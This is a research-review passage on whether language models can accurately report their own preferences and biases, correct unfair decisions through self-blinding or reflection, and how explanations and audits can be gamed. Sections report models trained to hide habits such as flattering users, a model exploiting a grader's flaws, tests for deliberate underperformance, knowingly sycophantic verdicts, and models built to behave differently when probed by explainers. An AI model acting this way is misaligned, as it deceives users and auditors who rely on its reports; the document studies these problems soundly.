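Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, where they could examine the internal processing. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B through an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They saved copies as the training went on, and two of these turned out very differently:

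| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of actual with intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of reported with actual weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000 the model chose much as the characters would, but its reports were poor. By checkpoint 3000 its reports were accurate, although the researchers had trained it only on choices. A bank that tested only its program's decisions would barely notice a difference between the two checkpoints.

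To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's contribution layer by layer. The model processes text through a stack of 64 layers, and the later checkpoint responded to removals five or six layers earlier in the stack than the earlier checkpoint did. They suspect that a preference has to appear early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words, which come later in the stack, to use it. An experiment on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B supports this. The model could not report its preferences accurately when they trained all its layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

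Not all models have this ability. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with the actual weights, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Google's Gemma-4 31B did not show the delay. Its reports improved along with its choices in some training runs and stayed poor in others.

### Comparing the circuits for deciding and reporting

If a report draws on the same internal preference that drives the decision, the same parts of the model should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with *attribution patching*, a fast way of estimating what would happen if one switched individual components on or off. It works as follows:

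1. Turn the adapter up from off to full strength in small steps.
2. At each step, multiply what each component contributes by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in that contribution.
3. Average over the steps. Each component now has a score for how much it moves the output towards that of the fully trained model.
4. Do this once while the model makes decisions and once while it reports weights, which gives two lists of scores.
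5. Compare the lists by the cosine of the angle between them, as Izzidien did with word vectors. This similarity is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones.

With three components, decision scores of (3, 1, 0) and report scores of (2, 1, 0) have a similarity of 0.99, because the same components score highest in both tasks. If the report scores were (0, 1, 3), the similarity would be 0.10.

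The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters. Both members of a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was built on checkpoint 1000 and the other on checkpoint 3000. All 64 models made good decisions, but only those built on the later checkpoint gave faithful reports. The average similarity between deciding and reporting was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, layer 38 was the most important for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 was the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was the most important for deciding.

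Attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report about its preferences can share a cause with its decisions. An auditor could apply the method without understanding the report. But the method separates groups of models, and the two groups' similarity scores overlap. High similarity suggests that a report is faithful, but low similarity is weak evidence either way. All the faithful models also came from one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones from the other, so some other difference between the checkpoints might have contributed to the gap. Within checkpoint 1000, similarity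 correlated only weakly (0.197) with how accurately the model reported on each character. A bank could not yet use the method to certify an individual program, much less one of its refusals.

### Planted concepts and simpler explanations

Lindsey planted a concept directly in a model instead of training it to have a preference. Text in capital letters produces a certain pattern of activity inside a model. Lindsey added this pattern while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was processing an ordinary prompt, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It reported one, related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time.

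Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results are weaker evidence of introspection than they seem. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they didn't directly alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injected thought. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual.

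One of the two conditions Singh and colleagues set for introspection is privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce the report from the input alone. Some earlier experiments fail this condition. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states, but a simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well.

Their other condition is that the model must represent its own state as a state, which they call second-order computation. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. Its report would be accurate and caused by the altered state, but they would not call it self-monitoring. Self-simulation does not meet this standard either. Plunkett's models might also be drawing only on stored knowledge about themselves.

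An auditor probably doesn't need second-order computation. If a program reports a high weight on religion when the weight is high and not when it is low, the bank can act on the report, even if the mechanism is as simple as a smoke alarm. The objection about unusual states is more serious for the bank, because discrimination may be part of the program's normal operation, leaving it nothing unusual to detect.

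Two papers provide some evidence of a more specific mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an earlier Gemma model detects injected concepts. Some features promote the answer "No" by default, and others, which respond to many kinds of disturbance, suppress the first group. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and which position it names. Both papers support a causal link between the disturbance and the report, but a general detector of disturbances is also roughly what Singh and colleagues suspected.

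In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how hard such a report is to produce. They gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its processing of one, and asked it which one. They also trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to find the answer from the model's internal activity.

| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
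| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion words or word pieces | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released version | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was easy to read from inside the model long before the model could report it, and part of it was there before training. A model's failure to mention a factor is therefore poor evidence that the factor left no trace inside it. The model's success is also less impressive because the disturbance was four times as strong as its typical activity. When the researchers disturbed a later layer at the same relative strength, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. These tests don't show that a model can report how much an applicant's religion mattered among twenty other facts, which is a much harder task.

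### A hidden weight on a protected attribute

Plunkett's method could directly test whether a model can report its own discrimination. Researchers would invent a hundred loan officers, each choosing between pairs of applicants who differ in income, debts, years in their job, size of the loan and religion. They would randomly draw the weight each officer gives these five factors, so that a given religion helped applicants as often as it hurt them, and train a model on the choices alone. After checking that the model's decisions depended on religion, they would ask it in a new conversation how much weight it gives each factor.

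They would have to score the weight on religion separately. Suppose the model answers like this for one officer:

| Fact about the applicant | Actual weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 70 | 65 |
| Debts | −100 | −90 |
| Years in job | 20 | 25 |
| Size of loan | −35 | −30 |
| Religion (1 = minority, 0 = majority) | −60 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.92, higher than the 0.83 that Qwen3-32B reached across all its characters, even though the report does not reveal the discrimination at all. The important comparison is across all hundred officers. If reports about religion were as accurate as reports about income, the model would be able to disclose this kind of discrimination. If the religion reports stayed near zero while the others were accurate, something would be suppressing the religion reports specifically.

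Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest work is *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026), which gave five language models 1,000 old German credit records that included the applicant's sex and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. It estimated the weight each model gave to each fact from the model's decisions, and also collected the weights the model stated. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the weight of foreign-worker status as high in 56.8% of cases. In its decisions, foreign-worker status received a 0.15 share of the total weight, about the same as the bank had given to ordinary facts such as housing. The share dropped to 0.03 when the prompt described the bank's past policy, which had relied on foreign-worker status.

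The stated weights seem to exaggerate the role of a protected attribute rather than hide it. But the models already had these weights before the study, so their statements could be based on a guess about what banks used to do. All five models also matched the bank's decisions at close to chance, so they are a poor stand-in for a working loan program.

### Whether training a model to appear unbiased damages its reports

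Developers train models not to express prejudice. A model can satisfy this training by changing what it says about race or religion without changing its decisions, and its self-reports would then become less accurate.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a split of this kind when they compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it a well-behaved assistant. When they asked the model directly whether it agreed that black goes with things like guilt and weapons, the rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% before training to 8.1% after. When they asked it to assign the words "black" and "white" to such things, the rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

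In a smaller Llama 3 model, Sun and colleagues found a likely reason for the biased answers. After the training, the model tended to process the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours rather than races, so its safeguards against racism did not activate. Adding an internal signal for race reduced biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. The researchers did not ask for reports about weights, but their result suggests that if a model doesn't represent race as race while it decides, it may have nothing accurate to report afterwards.

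Training can also block a report that the model could otherwise give. Assistants commonly learn to deny having thoughts or inner states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing the internal signal for refusing requests raised Gemma's detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar pattern, where signs of detection appear in a model's middle layers and fade in the last ones. The paper lists training as one possible cause but does not test this.

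But later training can also help. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models that had only had their initial training reported injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. They could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, a standard way to teach a model good behaviour. The effect on a bank's program would probably depend on which answers the developers had rewarded. Rewarding the answer "I gave religion no weight" whatever the decisions were would make the program's reports unreliable.

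Such damage may be partly reversible. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an adapter that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour, and trained it on hundreds of models whose habits were known. They then tested it on 56 other models that other researchers had given hidden bad habits, such as flattering users, and trained not to disclose them. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their habit correctly at least some of the time, so in those models the training had hidden the self-knowledge without erasing it.

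With the adapter, a model trained to exploit an automated grader's flaws reported 16 of 52 habits, but never the aim behind them. The adapter also produces false reports. In a test for deliberate underperformance, 15.8% of responses from comparable models without that habit still described something like it. A bank using such an adapter would have to check any report of religious bias by changing the applicant's religion and running the decision again.

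The experiment with loan officers could settle the question for fairness. After training the random weights into the models, researchers could teach half of them to state that religion never counts, and confirm that their choices still depended on it. If reports about religion were inaccurate in that half only, the fairness training would be the cause. Researchers could then attach an adapter like the one from Shenoy and colleagues to see whether any accurate reports could be recovered.

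## Whether a model can correct its own unfair decisions

A model that cannot report its own bias might still be able to stop acting on it. Suppose a loan officer suspects that an applicant's sex affected a refusal, and tells the bank's model to decide again and ignore her sex. To do that properly, the model has to reach the decision it would have made without information about her sex, even though her file still states it.

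People are bad at estimating what they would have thought without a fact they know. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) cites experiments in which people failed to do this even when explicitly told to overcome the effect of knowing the fact. Since people can't forget a fact at will, a fair-minded person has to guess how biased they are and correct for it. They leave some of the bias in place if they guess too low and reverse it if they guess too high.

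### Telling a model to avoid bias

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can avoid harmful outputs when instructed to, which they call *moral self-correction*. Earlier researchers had tried this on a much smaller model and found that instructions did not make its answers less biased. One of the 2023 tests used BBQ, a large set of questions about stereotypes. Many of them resemble the earlier question about the restaurant that blew up, where the correct answer is that the text doesn't say.

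Without instructions, larger models gave more stereotyped answers. Adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer reversed this trend. The effect appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, that sentence combined with reasoning about how to avoid bias cut the bias score by 84%. The researchers never gave the models a definition of bias or explained how they would measure it.

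In another test, models decided whether to admit a law student to a course, and only the student's race varied. The largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. With the instruction and the reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. Earlier in its training, the same model had treated the two equally under the same prompt. The instruction seems to have shifted decisions in one direction by an amount that depended on the training, much as a person might overcorrect for a bias without knowing its size.

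The BBQ result has a different weakness, because a model can avoid stereotypes by never committing itself. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, also used BBQ questions that do contain the answer. For the small model Mistral 7B, they compared plain questions with questions that had a short debiasing phrase attached:

| Mistral 7B | Plain question | With debiasing phrase |
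|---|---|---|
| Correct when the text doesn't give the answer | 35.9% | 90.0% |
| Correct when the text gives the answer | 77.3% | 17.1% |
| "Unknown" when the text gives the answer | 13.4% | 77.1% |

In the first row, the model had mostly learned to answer "unknown", which made the result look like a great success. These are older models, and the larger GPT-3.5 was less evasive. Still, if a bank's program responded to every reminder about bias by calling the file incomplete, it would approve almost no applicants and still get an excellent score on the usual test.

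### Pretending not to know

Christian and Mazor prevented this by requiring a yes or a no. They adapted 65 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 dataset. In each, somebody must make a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion, and "yes" always favours that person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, giving 520 prompts. They also included a version of each scenario that left out race and sex and used "they". They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

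For each prompt, they recorded how strongly the model leaned towards yes:

response = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

A response of 0 means yes and no are equally likely. The error is the distance between a model's response to the full prompt and its response to the blinded version. An error of 1.34 can move a 50% chance of approval to 79%, and an error of 3.85 can move it to 98%.

| What the prompt asked for | Average error, Qwen | Average error, GPT-4.1 |
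|---|---|---|
| A decision, with no mention of bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What it would have decided if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the most direct request for the blinded decision moved them furthest. Some of this movement may come from the changed wording of the question, since the instructions also tended to make the models more likely to say yes in general. A shift that affects everyone equally is not discrimination, and the instructions did narrow the differences between groups, but they didn't eliminate them. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them.

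In a scholarship scenario, the gender bias reversed. GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 when the prompt didn't mention bias, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' race and gender. Qwen shifted from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 after an instruction not to discriminate.

The researchers also put a version without race or sex into the conversation and told the models to consider only that version. The differences between groups were then too small to detect, but the average errors were 3.81 and 7.25. The original version was still in the conversation, and the models could not ignore it.

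### Asking a copy that never saw the fact

Unlike a person, a language model can put the question to an exact copy of itself. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. They gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the answer. The copy has no access to the conversation, so a fact that the prompt leaves out cannot affect its answer.

In an invented hiring case, a woman and a man submit the same résumé, and the employer interviews anyone for whom the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no".

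| Condition | Woman's response | Man's response | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.6 (65% yes) | −0.2 (45% yes) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Told to ignore sex | 1.8 (86% yes) | 1.5 (82% yes) | 0.3 | 2.05 |
| Answer from the blinded copy | −0.4 (40% yes) | −0.4 (40% yes) | 0 | 0 |

With full information, the woman gets an interview and the man doesn't. After the instruction to ignore sex, both get one, which would satisfy an employer who checked only for equal treatment. But the blinded copy would have rejected both. The instruction hid most of the bias by lowering the standard, and the employer would now interview people who are too weak by its program's own standard.

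The models did not reliably consult a copy. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted one in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never consulted one. They also made mistakes when removing race and gender from their requests. GPT-4.1 never stated either outright, but after the instruction to ignore them, 33% of its requests revealed the person's gender through "he" or "she", as did 78% of Qwen's.

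Christian and Mazor therefore wrote correct requests themselves and tested what the models did with the reply. Both models overwhelmingly adopted the copy's answer. Their errors fell below the level they had shown with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group. This is good evidence that models will use a blinded answer when they have one, but it doesn't show that they would obtain one on their own. A bank would do better to have ordinary software remove the protected attributes and send the request to the copy.

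### Implicit and deliberate bias

Consulting a copy also helps distinguish implicit bias from intentional bias. If a model decides unfairly but changes its decision after seeing the blinded answer, the bias was implicit, since the model only lacked the information it needed. If it sees the blinded answer and overrules it whenever that suits one side, Christian and Mazor regard the bias as intentional. By this test, the race and gender biases were implicit.

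The results were different for flattery. The researchers wrote up 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and gave the models both sides of each, changing only the label that showed which side was the user's. Both models strongly favoured whichever side was labelled as the user's. A warning not to favour the user barely helped Qwen and made GPT-4.1 biased against the user.

The blinded copies' prompts identified people only as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted its copy's verdict 79% of the time overall, 83% when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen showed a similar difference. Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic.

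"Knowingly" may be too strong. The user's label is still in the prompt when the model writes its final answer, so the label that biased its first answer could also bias its choice of when to accept the copy's answer. The distinction is still useful to an auditor because the request, the copy's answer and the final decision are all on record. A bank could count how often its model rejected the copy's answer for applicants of each religion, without settling what the model intended.

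### When other details reveal the attribute

The blinded copy can still be biased if other details in the file hint at what was withheld. In the hiring case, suppose the résumé also lists baking as a hobby. If the copy associates baking with women and scores women lower, its decision will still be biased, and the employer will trust it more because it came from a blinded copy.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can infer a job candidate's ethnicity and gender from details such as languages and hobbies. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions without names by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. All 18 models tested could identify ethnicity, mainly from languages, with F1 scores of at least 0.925 out of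 1, and gender, mainly from hobbies and activities, with scores of at least 0.911. Although qualifications were identical, the models favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men. Asking the models for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the disparities, and increased them for some models.

The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would probably reveal less. An employer could also delete the hobbies. But it can't delete everything that carries information about sex or ethnicity, because some of it, such as the languages a tour guide speaks, matters for the job.

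Self-blinding thus has the same limit as leaving race off an insurance form. The insurer that charges more for red cars would pass the test, and a blinded copy could not separate out the influence of race on car colour because it has no information about race. Christian and Mazor accept that a fair decision sometimes requires information that blinding would remove, and suggest training models to choose carefully what information to give their copies.

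### Asking the model to look again

A simpler approach is to have the model review its answer, but two recent studies seem to disagree about whether this works. *BIASFREEBENCH* (Xu, He et al., 2025) compared eight ways of reducing bias in seven models. Asking Qwen3-8B to check its answer for bias and respond again raised its share of bias-free answers on BBQ from 50% to 91%. In *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026), a similar request lowered the same model's BBQ score from 95.2 to 91.0.

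The results probably differ because the studies used different questions. Xu and colleagues used only questions that the text doesn't answer, listed two people as the options, and counted any answer except the stereotyped one as bias-free. An unprejudiced model that picked one of the two at random would score 50%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model declining to choose, and this design cannot detect the evasiveness that Yang and colleagues found. In the other study, the model's first answers were mostly right, so a second look could turn more right answers into wrong ones. Across eight tests, two of them on general reasoning, the second look lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 77.5 to 64.0. On a fairness test based on credit decisions, the score fell from 52.2 to 33.2.

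Xu and colleagues also found that prompts generally reduced bias more than training did and worked better in larger models. One prompt, which came close to self-blinding, had the model rewrite the question to remove anything that might lead to bias, then answer the new version in a fresh session. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 52% to 96% on BBQ, but only from 77% to 79% on long conversations, where rewriting was harder and sometimes changed the question's meaning.

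A fresh session helps even if the reviewer sees everything. In *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer BBQ questions and revise its answers after feedback. In one question, a Hindu and a Mormon are touring a farm, and the model has to say who was looking for an animal to sacrifice. It chose the Hindu. When it reviewed this answer in the same conversation, it gave itself full marks and said the answer avoided stereotypes. A separate copy of the model gave the answer zero, because the text doesn't say that either person wanted an animal.

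Across all questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 77.9% without feedback, 90.1% with feedback in the same conversation and 93.5% with feedback from a separate copy. The copy had the same biases and the same information, so part of the trouble with self-review must come from continuing a conversation in which the model has already given its answer. The reviewer's bias also mattered. Feedback from GPT-3.5, the most biased model in the study, brought accuracy to only 80.6%.

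Reflection may also help some groups more than others. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on descriptions of a person built from twelve pairs of traits, such as tall or short and Christian or Muslim. It measured how pleasant or unpleasant each description was in the model's internal representation. After a prompt to reconsider without stereotypes, the variance of this measure across descriptions fell by 73% to 88% on average, depending on the model. A 73% fall in variance reduces the standard deviation by about half.

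For individual traits, the measured difference between two groups shrank in only 53% to 70% of cases, and in some it grew. These figures make the results look worse than they were, because Zhang and colleagues divide each difference by the overall spread. If a difference shrinks by a quarter while the spread halves, their measure goes up by half. But the answers were also uneven across groups. When asked whether a description matched common expectations, Llama 3 8B switched to "it cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of heterosexual people and for only 48.1% of homosexual people. A bank that tested a reflection prompt only on its average effect would miss this difference between groups.

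### Training a model to interrupt itself

Models that reason in text could in principle catch a biased step before it affects the answer. Feng and colleagues tested this by writing a biased first step into the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. In their example, the model compares two candidates for chief executive, an "ambitious" man and a "supportive" woman, and its reasoning begins with the claim that such roles require dominance, "so the male candidate Alex..."

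In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the model wrote something like "Wait" or "But", a sign that it was reconsidering. Even then, it usually went on to justify the biased claim. Each new word a model writes depends on the words before it, so a biased opening makes a biased continuation more likely. The researchers see this as a gap between detecting a bias and correcting it, although a "But" is fairly weak evidence of detection.

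They then trained Qwen3-8B to do better, in three stages:

1. The model learns from pairs of biased and unbiased answers. It practises giving the unbiased answer directly, and also turning the biased answer into the unbiased one.
2. The training rewards the model for preferring unbiased reasoning to biased reasoning. It compares only the text from the first biased step onwards, so that it doesn't penalise sound reasoning before that point.
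3. The researchers force a biased start on new questions that have no answer key. The model revises its answer several times, and if the last revisions agree, the final one becomes a training example.

The second stage also discourages the model from improving only on easy examples. Let r<sub>j</sub> be the margin by which the model has come to prefer the unbiased reasoning in example j, out of B examples. The training then favours a high value of:

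J = (Σ r<sub>j</sub>)² / (B × Σ r<sub>j</sub>²)

J measures how evenly margins are spread across training examples. With two examples, margins of 2 and 2 give J = 1, while margins of 4 and 0 give J = 0.5. Feng and colleagues call J a measure of fairness, but it has nothing to do with groups of people.

Training raised the average over the eight tests from 77.5 to 81.7. A second look at the answers then raised it slightly, to 82.1, whereas before training a second look had lowered it sharply. The score on credit decisions rose from 52.2 to 65.8. The same training raised a Llama model's score from 52.3 to 81.4.

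But most of the improvement was in the model's first answers. The first stage brought Qwen3-8B's average to 80.6, and reviewing its answers added less than a point at any stage. On 1,000 BBQ questions without a forced start, the trained model made 26 errors instead of 89. The published rates imply that about 26 of the original 89 errors contained stereotyped reasoning, as did about 6 of the trained model's 26. So about two-thirds of the errors that disappeared had not been visibly stereotyped. The model may simply have become better at BBQ, which supplied its training examples, though its gains on other fairness tests suggest that it learned something more general. The third stage also carries a risk, because a prejudiced answer that survives every revision looks the same as a stable, correct one.

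### Correcting a decision without knowing what was wrong

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, used BBQ questions to test whether a model that fixes a biased answer has recognised the bias. After a model had successfully corrected itself, they asked it whether the stereotyped version of the story contained a stereotype about a particular group. It answered correctly in 66.6% of cases for gender, 64.9% for age and 63.2% for nationality. Guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so the models often corrected an answer without being able to identify whom it had stereotyped.

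The researchers then trained small models on short texts about such situations to find out which parts of a text help a model correct itself. Sentences about how to act, such as treating men and women equally, were essential. Leaving out sentences that stated a stereotype was present nearly always improved the results. A fuller explanation of why the situation involved a stereotype usually made the models worse than they had been with no training. The models seem to have learned which kind of answer to give when a prompt mentions bias.

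Training can connect a model's ability to diagnose an unfair decision with its ability to correct it. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to diagnose a moral error before correcting it, and reports that the correction depends on the diagnosis. But a bank can't assume this connection in a model without such training. If the model reverses its refusal of an application after a reminder about discrimination, the new decision may be fairer, but the reversal is poor evidence that the model could explain what was unfair about the refusal.

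Self-blinding doesn't require a diagnosis either. If the program refuses an applicant and its blinded copy approves her, and the difference persists over repeated runs, the bank can truthfully tell her that including her sex changed the decision. The bank would learn this by comparing two outputs, as an outside auditor could, not from anything the program had observed about itself. She still wouldn't know whether her sex had made her income look less secure or her debts look more serious.

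## Whether explanations mislead people or serve some groups worse

A bank that knows why its program refused an applicant can still choose which explanation to give her. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if she had earned twice as much. Both statements could be true, but the second gives her no grounds for complaint.

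### Fair-looking accounts of unfair models

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name. *Fairwashing* means promoting the false impression that a model is fair. They showed that a company could automate it, with a program that searched for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agreed with an unfair model but treated the groups more equally. It preferred rule lists with a low value of:

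(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the model give different answers, and unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. The weights β and λ set how much fairness and brevity count. The company could then show an auditor whichever list of rules suited it.

One model that predicted income from census data had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. A model that predicted reoffending had a gap of 17 points. The rule list for that model had a gap of 8 points, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people.

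An explanation can match most of a system's decisions and still understate the gap between groups. The lender in the earlier example approved 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose a rule list matches all of these decisions, except that it approves 100 of the people the lender refused in group B. It agrees with the lender in 95% of cases but shows a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. All of its errors concern group B, so an auditor needs to know which group an explanation is wrong about, as well as how often it is wrong.

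A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations also fit later decisions the company had not used to build them, and even other models' decisions. It concludes that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice.

### Deceiving attribution methods

An auditor could compute attributions directly instead of accepting the company's account. LIME and SHAP do this by changing details in a person's file and recording how the output changes, but the altered files often don't resemble any real person's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated on real files but gave harmless answers on the unrealistic ones.

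One of these models predicted reoffending from race alone. When it was disguised, LIME ranked a made-up, irrelevant input as the most important factor for every defendant in the test, and SHAP did the same for 84% of them. On German loan records, where the model decided by sex alone, the disguise worked in 91% of cases against LIME and 85% against SHAP. The model disguised against SHAP, however, gave the intended discriminatory answer in only 80% of the real loan cases.

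### What audits can now detect

Auditors can now catch this trick. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) compares a model's answers on the altered files with its answers on similar real ones. On three datasets, this method detected every deception and raised no false alarms if the alarm threshold was right. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but LIME needed one between 0.11 and 0.12, which an auditor would have no way of knowing in advance.

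The method would not catch a misleading rule list, or a bank that picks the more convenient of two true statements. An auditor could ignore explanations and test the decisions, but a company can falsify the decisions too if it recognises the auditor's queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then deleted the advertisements those searches would find.

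Their remedy is to hide which answers count. The company has to decide a large pool of cases, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor read some of the answers without revealing which ones. The auditor also needs a few cases whose true answers it already knows. If the company changes m of its n answers, the chance that k known cases expose it is:

1 − (1 − m/n)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose the lender wants to hide half of its 20-point gap from an auditor who examines 1,000 applicants from each group and knows the true answers for ten of the cases. The formulas from Godinot and colleagues give:

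| | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the lender supplies | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers it changes | 100 (5%) | 969 (9.7%) |
| Chance of detection | 40% | 64% |

With 969 changes, the lender has at least a 95% chance of passing the fairness test. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing, it would need only about 500 changes (5% again), and the chance of detection would fall back to 40%. Hiding the cases helps because a lender that cheats cautiously has to make extra changes as a safety margin.

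In experiments by Godinot and colleagues, hiding the cases often roughly doubled the chance of detection. But detection remained very unlikely when the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, even with 50 known answers, because a company can close the gap for a small group by changing only a few answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes designing audits that withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

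### Attribution scores put into words

An honest bank can also send misleading explanations. Few applicants can interpret a table of SHAP scores (Shapley values for a single prediction), so some developers use a language model to turn the scores into a letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested whether such letters are equally good for different groups.

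The researchers trained models on four datasets covering German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law school applicants. The models did not use protected attributes. From each dataset, the researchers took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction, such as a high credit risk. They gave five language models each person's details and the three factors with the largest SHAP scores, and each model wrote a letter explaining the decision in plain language. The researchers then checked whether each letter gave the factors in the right order and correctly stated whether each had helped or hurt.

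| Language model | Helped or hurt: correct | Order: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The small models sometimes listed a more plausible factor first, but more often they gave a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. They did this with 51% to 59% of the helpful factors, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the German data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk. This is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o-mini never described it correctly. An applicant who believed the letter might open an account and weaken her next application.

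Language models also invented reasons when there were none in the scores. For a third of the students, all three leading factors pointed towards passing, but two models described favourable facts as risks and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Such cases were common partly because the researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted 10% chance of failing. They would probably also occur at a bank with a very cautious cutoff.

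### Why women received less accurate explanations

For German loans, GPT-4o-mini correctly named the most important factor for 90% of men but only 65% of women. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that it tended to put the checking account first regardless of the scores. The checking account was the top factor for 57% of men and 38% of women, so this tendency produced more errors for women.

This probably explains only part of the gap. If the model had named the checking account every time, it would have been right for 57% of men and 38% of women, a gap of 19 points. The actual gap was 25 points. The rest may come from other details in the women's files or from chance, since the sample had only 40 women and 60 men.

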